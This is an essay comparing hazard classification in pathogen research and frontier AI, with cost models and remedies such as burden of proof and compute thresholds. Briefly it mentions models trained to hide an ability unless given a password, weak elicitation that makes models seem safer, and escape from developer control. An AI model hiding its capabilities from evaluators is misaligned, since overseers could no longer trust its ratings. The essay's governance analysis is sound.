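# Incentives for honest hazard classification in pathogen research and frontier AI

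## Who rates the hazard, and what the higher rating costs

Hazard classification is the official rating of how dangerous a piece of work is, and it determines which safeguards or permissions the work needs. Biologists have classified their experiments since the 1970s. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, began doing something similar in 2023. In both fields the first rating comes from the developer, which here means whoever wants to do the work: a scientist and their university, or the company that trains the model.

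A higher rating means more expense, a longer wait or a loss of permission for the developer. That gives the developer a motive for under-classification, which is rating work lower than the evidence supports. Reformers in both fields have proposed much the same six remedies. They would make the developer prove that its work is safe, presume a hazard once the work crosses a stated line, punish under-classification, protect developers who rate cautiously, protect insiders who report, or have a regulator pay for or assign the evaluator. How much any of these could achieve depends on how work is rated now and what the developer loses by rating it high.

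### Biosafety levels and risk groups

American laboratories use two easily confused scales, each running from 1 to 4. One of them, the risk group, classifies the organism. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes the four groups. Risk Group 1 agents cause no disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. Risk Group 3 agents can kill, though treatment may exist and the danger to the community is low. Risk Group 4 agents can also kill, but the danger to the community is high and there is usually no treatment.

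The biosafety level (BSL) describes the laboratory and how people work in it. At BSL-1, they work on open benches. At BSL-2, the laboratory restricts access during work, and people use a safety cabinet for anything that might splash or form an aerosol. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause lethal disease when inhaled, and it requires a specially engineered building. BSL-4 is for exotic agents that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment.

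The biosafety level depends on both the organism's risk group and the experiment. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis belongs to Risk Group 3, yet a hospital technician may handle a patient's sample at BSL-2 if the procedure produces no aerosol. Growing the same bacterium in culture calls for BSL-3. Two competent people can therefore assign different levels to work with the same organism without either misstating a fact.

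The institution makes that choice in consultation with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. If the work involves engineered genetic material and the institution receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, a local panel called an Institutional Biosafety Committee must review it. Many institutions also choose to send their committees other hazardous work.

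Downgrading has one outside check. A committee must currently get NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level of any project, according to NIH's comparison of current and proposed rules (2026). A draft policy of August 2026 would keep that check for the first request to lower containment for a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent, and would let the committee decide alone for Risk Group 2. It would also extend the rules to pathogens that nobody has engineered. Public comment closed in October. The check applies when a laboratory asks to lower an established level, so it does little about a project whose first rating was too low.

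Very little of this system has the force of law. The federal biosafety manual is advisory. The Congressional Research Service found only one program with enforceable legal penalties, the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a fixed list of dangerous agents and toxins (68 in August 2024). In 2022 the program had 234 registered institutions and companies and 8,516 registered people. Other federal rules mostly bind laboratories through the terms of their grants, so they generally do not apply to privately funded research.

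### Frontier safety frameworks

AI companies borrowed the idea of rising levels of containment. In a frontier safety framework, a company names capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability, and the safeguards it will apply once a model reaches them. Anthropic also borrowed the vocabulary, modelling its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels. In May 2025 the company placed Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, which requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but chose the higher rating because it could not rule that out.

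The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches one such level if it could help people with limited resources enough with mass-casualty weapons that the additional expected harm would be severe. The company runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching that level.

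Rating hazards in AI differs from rating them in biology in two ways. A microbiologist usually knows the organism before the experiment begins and can look up its risk group. An AI company trains a model, then tests it to find out what it can do. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out everything the model is capable of, so a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. Each AI company also writes its own scale, and no public body publishes one. All three companies have rewritten theirs at least once. OpenAI's 2023 scale had four levels, and the 2025 version kept the top two.

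### The three legal texts

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026, governs the most dangerous experiments in biology. It replaced a 2024 policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate work whose results someone could use to do harm, and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Much of the older policy started from lists of agents, but the new one starts from outcomes and applies to any biological agent.

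Its central category is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Work falls into it by meeting two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
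- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The federal government will not fund work that meets both conditions. Work that could potentially meet them is "potential DGOF", and an agency may fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it is not DGOF. All other work goes through the ordinary grant process, apart from separate restrictions on research abroad. The classification can therefore make a proposal fundable, delayed or unfundable, and the principal investigator makes the initial classification and attests to it in writing.

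The policy covers investigators who receive or apply for federal life-sciences funding, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that award it. An institution with any such funding must evaluate all its life-sciences research against the definitions, including work paid for by private donors or companies, and must report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF work once a year. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to do the same but does not require it. The prohibition does not cover purely computational work, such as designing a biological agent in software, unless a foreign country or entity of concern is involved.

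Officials and outside scientists disagree about how clear the policy is. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a short summary from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office, describes it as "a single, clear standard". The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such experiments, expects much uncertainty in practice and thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict.

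By mid-November 2026 the policy had mostly not been implemented. Agencies had 90 days (until 18 October) to create the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance, although the policy's opening section allows 180 days for the guidance. Institutions had 180 days (until 16 January 2027) to set up their own review panels. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept everything the agency had already flagged as potential DGOF on hold until NIH's own requirements are ready, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page describes the same pause. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, has entries up to 16 November, the day before the guidance deadline. It still listed the policy as a future change to watch and advised researchers to look out for agency guidance. The National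 Science Foundation, however, had drafted grant rules that replace the old term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

On the AI side, California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that such a company must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by certain routes, including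 expert-level help with a biological weapon and escape from the developer's control. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The law does not define what level of capability is too dangerous. It mainly requires companies to publish their own rules and follow them, so a company that commits to precise thresholds takes on more legal risk than one that stays vague.

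The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes more substantive duties. A company whose model is classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a company still defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable.

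### What the higher rating costs

For a biologist, the first consequence of the higher rating is delay. An investigator who marks a proposal as potential DGOF must complete a risk-benefit analysis with the institution's review panel before submitting it. If the agency is interested, a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan follow. The independent review comes next and should take no more than 90 days "to the extent practicable". A 30-day track is available only for declared emergencies and work critical to national security. An investigator who marks the same proposal as ordinary skips all of these steps. Even after the award, an investigator whose project drifts into potential DGOF should halt it and tell the funder.

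Higher containment costs money because converting a BSL-2 laboratory to BSL-3 requires engineering changes and staff specifically trained to work with potentially lethal agents. An institution without a BSL-3 laboratory may have to send the project elsewhere or drop it.

The largest cost of a higher rating is losing the grant. In June 2025 NIH announced that it would suspend funding for projects that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, terminate funding for some foreign ones, and accept no requests for exceptions. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that they would stay paused under the new policy. Critics there object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted work concerned antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen. Whatever the merits of the individual decisions, other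 investigators could see that colleagues whose work was labeled DGOF went without the money for more than a year.

A higher rating creates different work and expenses for an AI company. Before releasing the model, the company must build and test safeguards, which takes time while competitors sell their products. It must protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against better-equipped thieves. It may also have to limit the riskiest abilities to customers it has vetted. The safeguards continue to cost money after release. When Anthropic's researchers tested filters against weapons-related requests in early 2025, the filters added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. For a company with very many users, even that small increase would mean refusing a good number of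 harmless requests.

The highest ratings also have different consequences in the two fields. A DGOF rating ends a federally funded biologist's project, whereas the AI frameworks mostly allow work to continue once the safeguards are in place. The temptation to understate a hazard is probably strongest just below the threshold for a ban, where a small change of wording can save a whole grant.

### When under-classification pays

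A simple model makes the comparison explicit. Suppose a developer knows that its work belongs in the higher class. Let C be what the higher rating costs it, over and above the lower one. Let p be the chance that someone detects an under-classification and that punishment follows. Let S be the total sanction in that event, counting fines, lost funding, lost customers and a damaged reputation. An honest rating costs C for certain. A false one costs S with probability p and otherwise nothing, which comes to p × S on average. A developer that looks only at its own expected costs gains by under-classifying when

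C > p × S.

In an example with invented figures, an AI company has a finished model, and the higher rating would delay its release by two months. The delay would lose the company $15 million in profit and the extra security would cost $5 million, so C is $20 million. There is a 20 percent chance that any outsider examines the rating, a 50 percent chance that the examination uncovers the problem, and a 50 percent chance that a regulator then proves the case and punishes the company. The product of these chances, p, is 5 percent. If S is $100 million, the expected sanction is $5 million, and the company is $15 million better off claiming the lower rating.

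p would have to rise to C divided by S, or 20 percent, to remove that gain through detection alone. That is four times its present value. If only the sanction changed, S would have to rise to $400 million. Smaller changes can work in combination. For example, if C halves to $10 million and p doubles to 10 percent, the expected sanction equals the cost of honesty. But better detection is not enough by itself when the sanction is smaller than that cost. With C at $20 million and S at $15 million, the company would still save $5 million by under-classifying even if it were certain to be caught.

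The inequality leaves out the harm to everyone else. An escaped pathogen or a misused model could cost the public many billions, but the developer bears that loss only to the extent that a law, customer or funder passes it on through S. Many scientists and companies do care about the harm for its own sake, and they will rate honestly even when the model predicts they won't. For them, C, p and S describe the pressure that their conscience has to withstand.

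Each of the six remedies should work by moving one or more of these terms.

| Remedy | Intended effect | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the developer | C falls, p rises | The low rating now takes work to earn, so it saves less; the written case gives reviewers something to check |
| Presumptive thresholds | p rises | Outsiders can verify a countable line, such as training compute, more easily than a judgement |
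| Penalties for under-classification | S rises | A false rating costs more when someone exposes it |
| Safe harbours for precautionary ratings | C falls | A developer that rates high out of caution faces a smaller penalty, or none, for what it discloses |
| Whistleblower protection | p rises | Employees who know about a false rating can afford to report it |
| Evaluators whom a regulator pays or assigns | p rises | The tester has no client to please with a low rating |

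Because p and S are multiplied, a large sanction does little to deter when detection is rare. If p is one in a thousand, a $100 million sanction has an expected cost of $100,000.

This arithmetic assumes that the developer knows the true hazard, so it covers only lying. Developers can also under-classify by not looking. A laboratory can skip the assay that would show whether its altered virus spreads more easily, and a company can test its model with weak elicitation and accurately report that it found nothing alarming. Nobody in the organisation then knows that the rating is wrong, and an inspector will find no evidence of a lie in its files. Penalties for deliberate falsehood don't cover these cases, though the 2026 policy also threatens penalties for investigators who fail to recognise DGOF research that arises unexpectedly.

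The remaining route is a favourable reading of the rules. Under the United States Government's definition, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". One investigator may sincerely consider a 2 percent chance trivial while a colleague does not. AI companies have the same latitude when they decide whether a model's help to a would-be weapon-maker is "meaningful". A developer may never compare C with p × S, but the cost of the higher rating can still influence its decision, because people who stand to lose a grant or a launch date have a reason to find the convenient reading more persuasive. A heavier sanction might make such a developer reconsider, or it might only lead the developer to have a lawyer document the same reading more carefully.

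## The case for making the developer prove the work is safe

Developers gain from not looking for hazards, or from reading vague rules in their own favor, only if doubtful work gets the lower hazard rating by default. Supporters of shifting the burden of proof want doubtful work to get the higher rating until the developer produces evidence for the lower one.

Supporters argue that the developer should have to prove the work is safe because it understands the work best, chooses which tests to run, and can usually run them more cheaply than a regulator could. The developer also collects the grant or revenue if the work goes ahead at the lower rating, while other people bear most of the loss if that rating is wrong. Supporters add that wrongly delaying a safe project is easier to correct than wrongly approving a dangerous one, because the safe project can still go ahead after a six-month wait,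 whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus or a stolen copy of a model.

Officials and researchers in both fields support parts of this position. In an opinion article, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote of the 2026 policy that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks" (quoted in Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that frontier AI developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

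### Doubt about the class in European law

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms* (2009) contains the plainest version of the rule. Contained use means work with modified microbes behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The directive does not cover unmodified pathogens.

The user, meaning the person or institution responsible for the work, assesses the risk and assigns one of four classes, from class 1 (no or negligible risk) to class 4 (high risk). Each class has a matching level of containment. Under Article 4(4), if there is doubt about the right class, the user must apply the stricter measures unless there is "sufficient evidence" for weaker ones and the national regulator agrees. According to a recital in the preamble, the stricter measures last until appropriate data justify relaxing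 them.

Suppose a laboratory adds a gene to a virus and cannot tell whether the change lets the virus infect new kinds of cell. The work belongs in class 3 if it does and in class 2 if it does not. The laboratory has to use class 3 measures while it runs experiments that could answer the question, and then take the results to the regulator. Because the laboratory bears the burden of the stricter measures, it has a reason to find out whether they are needed.

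The regulator must check that the class is correct. It can ask the user to change the class and can suspend the work in the meantime. But it sees much less of the work in the lower classes. Class 3 and 4 projects need written consent, which can take up to 45 days at premises that already have clearance for that class and 90 days elsewhere. A class 2 project needs a notification and can start at once if the premises have the right clearance. After the first notification of the premises, class 1 projects need no notification, and the user keeps the risk assessment on file. A user who wrongly puts a project in class 1 therefore avoids the review most likely to catch the mistake. The rule also depends on somebody admitting doubt, so it doesn't apply when a user is confident in the wrong class.

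### New medical devices start in the highest class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in three classes, and devices in class III, the highest, generally need full premarket approval. By law, new types of device go into class III automatically, "regardless of the level of risk they pose" in the words of the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process* (2021). A device is treated as new if it has no predicate, an existing legal device to which it is equivalent. The agency can therefore apply the default before anyone has worked out how dangerous the device is, and without anyone having to admit doubt.

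A company can ask the FDA to move a device from class III to class I or II by filing a De Novo request. It must explain the risks it knows or reasonably should know about and propose a way to control each. It must also show that general controls, with special controls for that type of device if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, if the data are insufficient, the agency declines the request and the device stays in class III, where the company may not legally sell it without another form of authorisation.

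If the FDA grants the request, the company can sell the device immediately. The agency also creates a classification for that type of device, and later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate instead of repeating the original proof. The electrocardiogram app on the Apple Watch entered class II by this route in 2018.

Congress created the route only in 1997, 21 years after the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. It wanted to stop companies and the FDA from spending money on full approval for devices that did not need it. At first, a company had to file an ordinary application and have the FDA find that its device had no equivalent before it could ask for the lower class. In 2012 Congress let companies ask for the lower class directly. This history suggests that an automatic high rating is tolerable only if there is a workable way to lower it, and that lawmakers may take decades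 to create one.

This default also has a weakness, because a company can escape it by persuading the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company therefore has a reason to present a new product as a familiar one, much as a biologist might describe a risky experiment as a routine extension of earlier work.

### Attestation and "potential" gain-of-function research

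The United States Government policy of July 2026 starts with a much lighter burden by requiring a written attestation from the investigator. Before signing it, the investigator must consider biological, informational and technological risks. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the institution attests that the investigator classified the work correctly. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering and must identify any restricted work that the investigator and institution missed. An investigator who makes a false negative attestation can lose federal funding, and the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year.

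The burden is heavier for the middle category, potential DGOF research, which must pass independent review before an agency can fund it. The investigator's risk mitigation plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research takes place, and a plan for doing DGOF research safely does not qualify. For example, a virologist might replace a live virus with a version that cannot reproduce. The developer can meet this burden by changing the work as well as by collecting evidence about it.

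The category's lower boundary is the "non-trivial likelihood" test. This test excludes experiments in which the relevant experts would consider an outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, though they need not be highly confident that it will happen. The work becomes DGOF once the risk of a listed outcome is "substantial". The policy gives no number for either boundary.

Growing a flu virus repeatedly in mammalian cells might produce a more transmissible strain. If specialists would put the chance at one in a million, the work is presumably ordinary. At one in three, it would probably carry a substantial risk. At one in 50, specialists could disagree about whether it is potential DGOF at all. The test depends on what experts would expect, so investigators can't defend a classification by saying they were personally optimistic. But the investigator is usually the expert closest to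 the experiment and applies the test first.

The policy also leaves a gap in the burden of proof, because an investigator who signs a negative attestation skips the risk-benefit analysis. If two investigators are equally uncertain, only the one who admits it has to prove the work acceptable. Agencies could narrow the gap in their guidance by requiring a page of reasons with each negative attestation, stating which of the seven outcomes the investigator considered and on what evidence.

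### Rule-out evaluations and safety cases

An AI company can try to earn the lower rating with a rule-out evaluation, a test on which a poor result is strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers usually choose a task that is easier than causing the harm itself. If a model cannot find the mistake in a standard laboratory procedure, it is unlikely to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, since a model may correct written procedures well and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. When a model does well, the test has shown neither that it is safe nor that it is dangerous. If the company bears the burden of proof, the model then gets the higher rating.

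A safety case puts such results into a larger argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. A safety case has to specify the objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds.

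Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The developer would have to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. It would argue that the model is not capable of causing serious harm because it stays below a series of capability limits. The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts, reports from outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much users could improve it after release. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the company must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

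In a safety case, a company must also defend its own thresholds. Even if its model falls below the threshold in its frontier safety framework, the company has to explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release. A company that chose a convenient threshold would therefore have to justify it.

Safety cases came from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following fixed design rules led developers to think through the safety of the whole system. For AI, Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments require developers of high-risk systems to show that they keep risk below set limits. Buhl and colleagues are more cautious and want companies to start producing safety cases voluntarily, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation.

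The companies' frameworks partly adopt this idea. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy applied it to the rating itself, requiring the company to show that a new model was sufficiently far below the relevant threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for a safety case review before the release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Google DeepMind review and OpenAI's safeguards report mainly concern whether protections are adequate after a model has received the higher rating.

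The EU's code of practice for AI goes further than these because companies that sign it must submit their argument to an outside authority, the European Commission's AI Office. They must explain in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

### How a strict bar rewards a better test

Suppose that 10 of 100 projects are hazardous and that a test wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It then flags 9 safe projects and clears 81. If it catches only 40 percent of the hazardous projects, it flags 4 and clears 6. A cleared project therefore still has a 6.9 percent chance (6 in 87) of being hazardous, down from 10 percent before the test.

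In general, let h be the share of projects that are hazardous, s the share of hazards that the test catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The chance of a hazard after a clean result is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

Suppose the regulator grants the lower rating only if that chance is below 1 percent.

| Hazards the test catches | Clean results per 100 projects | Hazardous projects among them | Chance of hazard after a clean result | Rating after a clean result |
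|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87 | 6 | 6.9% | Higher |
| 80% | 83 | 2 | 2.4% | Higher |
| 95% | 81.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% | Lower |

If every project got the lower rating unless a test flagged it, the worst test would suit the developer best, because it gives an 87 percent chance of the lower rating, against 81.5 percent for the best test. The worst test is probably also cheaper. Under the 1 percent bar, however, the two weaker tests never earn the lower rating. Only a test that catches at least about 92 percent of hazards is worth running, so the developer has a reason to pay for good elicitation or a more sensitive assay.

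Requiring developers to prove their work is safe is attractive mainly because it gives those who would otherwise avoid looking for hazards a reason to look harder, without anyone having to prove bad faith.

The bar works only if the developer is honest about the numbers that go into it. If the developer persuades the regulator that 1 percent of such projects are hazardous, instead of 10 percent, even the weakest test leaves only a 0.7 percent chance that the project is hazardous, and the project passes. The developer could also exaggerate how many hazards its test catches, but reviewers can check that claim with known hazards. A biologist can run the assay on a strain already known to have the dangerous trait. AI researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then checked whether testers without the password could bring it out.

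The remedy does less against outright lying. In the earlier example of the invented AI company, the higher rating cost $20 million and the expected sanction for under-classification was $5 million. If the company had to spend $6 million on testing to get the lower rating, C would fall to $14 million. It would still gain $9 million by rigging the tests, unless the written case made detection much easier. The chance of detection and punishment would have to rise from 5 to 14 percent to remove the gain.

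### Proving a negative with tests that wear out

Critics object that nobody can prove something is harmless. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it, according to a translation on 虎嗅网. The objection is especially serious for the American policy because investigators have to classify their work before they do it.

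None of the three legal versions demands certainty, however. The European directive refers to sufficient evidence, the device rules to reasonable assurance, and the American policy to what experts would expect. The standard should be one that a good developer can meet. If the best available test caught 85 percent of hazards, a clean result would still leave a 1.8 percent chance of a hazard, so nobody could meet the 1 percent standard. Developers would then gain nothing by spending money on testing, and they would have a strong incentive to argue that the rule did not cover them.

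Even the best test in the table falls far short of the one-in-ten-million objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, because it leaves a 0.6 percent chance that the model is hazardous. To meet the objective, the chance that a hazardous model causes a disaster of that size in a given year would have to be below about one in 61,000. A capability test doesn't measure that chance, so somebody has to estimate it from what they know about attackers and safeguards, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

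A related objection is that tests saturate. As models improve, they succeed at the easy tasks that rule-out evaluations depend on, and those tasks stop being useful. The company then has to pay for a harder test, such as a trial that compares novices working with and without the model, or accept the higher rating, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers of more dangerous systems would have to argue that their safeguards work, or that the system would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledged that researchers did not yet know how to provide that kind of assurance reliably.

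Saturated tests make it hard to prove that a model is incapable, but they are a weak reason to put the burden of proof back on the regulator. A regulator who had to prove danger couldn't do so with a saturated test, so the model would keep its low rating just as it was becoming more capable. If the developer has the burden instead, the model gets the higher rating, which is the more cautious error. However, once every new model gets the higher rating, the rating no longer distinguishes the more dangerous models from the rest, and it becomes more useful to debate whether the safeguards are good enough.

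### Delay, and who decides whether the proof is good enough

The burden also falls on safe work. With the best test in the example, false alarms still give 9 of the 90 safe projects the higher rating. If the best available test catches only 80 percent of hazards, all 90 get the higher rating. Even a successful application takes time. The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request, while the agency's performance goal is 150 review days. That count excludes time on hold, and a company may take up to 180 days to answer a request for more information, so a request that met the goal could take 330 days.

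Biologists fear that the delay will discourage useful research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the 2026 policy defines its categories so broadly that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that prevents illness. Gronvall told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the policy was intended to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

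European industry has also asked for change. *Unlocking the potential of genetically modified microbial products in Europe* (2026), from the trade association EuropaBio, calls for a single regulation on micro-organisms, including their contained use, with a classification that reflects existing knowledge. EuropaBio argues that this would make investment more predictable while preserving current safety standards. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 is narrower. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, it would amend the rules on placing modified microbes on the market, which are in a different directive.

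These complaints are strongest when work is stopped by default and developers have no working way to get it approved. The 40 American projects that NIH paused in 2025 cannot yet use the new review to show that they are acceptable, because the agency has not finished its requirements, and 虎嗅网 reports that NIH has since paused at least several more. For those investigators, the burden of proving safety is in effect a ban with no end date. The European directive and the device rules both set deadlines for the regulator, although time spent waiting for information does not count. These deadlines do not help a developer with weak evidence, but they limit how long the regulator can leave good evidence unreviewed.

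The most damaging objection is that making the developer prove safety achieves little if the developer also judges the proof. A European laboratory has to convince a national regulator, and a device company has to convince the FDA. But under a voluntary frontier safety framework, the developer sets the threshold, chooses the test, estimates how much the test would miss and decides whether the result is good enough. It could meet the 1 percent bar in the example by changing any of those choices.

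Critics of safety cases in other industries argue, as Buhl and colleagues report, that a good case is very hard to write or review, so a poor one can create false confidence. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. A written case has some value even when the company judges it, because it exposes assumptions that a colleague, and later perhaps a court, can challenge. But its author wants the model released and will tend to look for evidence that supports release. A reviewer therefore needs the expertise to find what the author left out and the authority to refuse a lower hazard rating. Buhl and colleagues count building that capacity among the main obstacles for both companies and regulators.

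## The case for thresholds that presume a hazard

A duty to prove safety has no effect on a developer who never admits that its work might be hazardous. A presumptive threshold takes that decision away from the developer by basing the rating in law on something people can count or look up, such as the computing power used to train a model or the species in a laboratory's freezer. Work that meets the threshold gets the higher rating unless the developer shows that it should not.

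Supporters like such a threshold because it leaves the developer little to interpret. Honest virologists can disagree about what counts as a "non-trivial likelihood", so a dishonest one can pass off a false rating as honest disagreement. It is much harder to disagree in good faith about whether a model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer whose model is over the threshold has to report a false number to get the lower rating, and an investigator can disprove a number more easily than an optimistic judgement.

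For the invented AI company, an examination had a 50 percent chance of uncovering the problem, and a regulator then had a 50 percent chance of proving it. If a threshold based on something countable raises both chances to 90 percent, the chance of a sanction, p, rises from 5 to about 16 percent. The expected sanction rises from $5 million to about $16 million, still less than the $20 million cost of the higher rating. So although the threshold makes a lie easier to prove, the company still gains by lying unless the chance of an examination also rises, from 20 to about 25 percent.

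### The European presumption at 10^25 operations

A model's training compute is the total number of simple calculations, known as floating-point operations, used to train it. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several practical reasons for regulating by compute. A company can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, the rule mainly affects companies with a lot of money. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best proxy available before release for what a model might be able to do, though an imperfect one.

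The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them belongs in the systemic-risk class.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so they should estimate the total before the main training run and may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. If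 the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking the computing it actually uses.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must supply evidence, which should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Promised safeguards do not help, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that the model still poses. The provider must also carry out all the duties of the higher class while it waits for an answer, so it cannot delay them by filing a weak argument. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to have been misleading.

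The Act also lists uses of AI that it presumes are high-risk, such as certain uses in hiring, but this presumption is much weaker because the developer decides whether it has rebutted it. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider that considers its listed system harmless enough for an exception documents its own assessment and registers the system. Authorities see the assessment if they ask for it.

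The compute presumption treats models above a threshold as "high-impact", which the Commission interprets relative to the most advanced models of the day. A provider could therefore get the lower rating for a model that would have been at the frontier two years earlier, even though it could help a weapon-maker just as much now as then. The rule is better at finding leading models than dangerous ones. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute this way, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny.

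The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the presumption. The Commission's text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to either article, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes changes that mainly postpone duties for high-risk systems.

### Counting operations

For a common type of language model, the Commission's guidelines accept a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

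Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text that it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

That is 10 percent below the European line. The company would cross it by training on another 1.7 trillion tokens.

However, the number is approximate. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent of the reported estimate, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10^25. The company must also count more than the main training run. If it has the same model write 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic training text and keeps only the best tenth, the compute for all 10 trillion counts. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 10^24 to the original 9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

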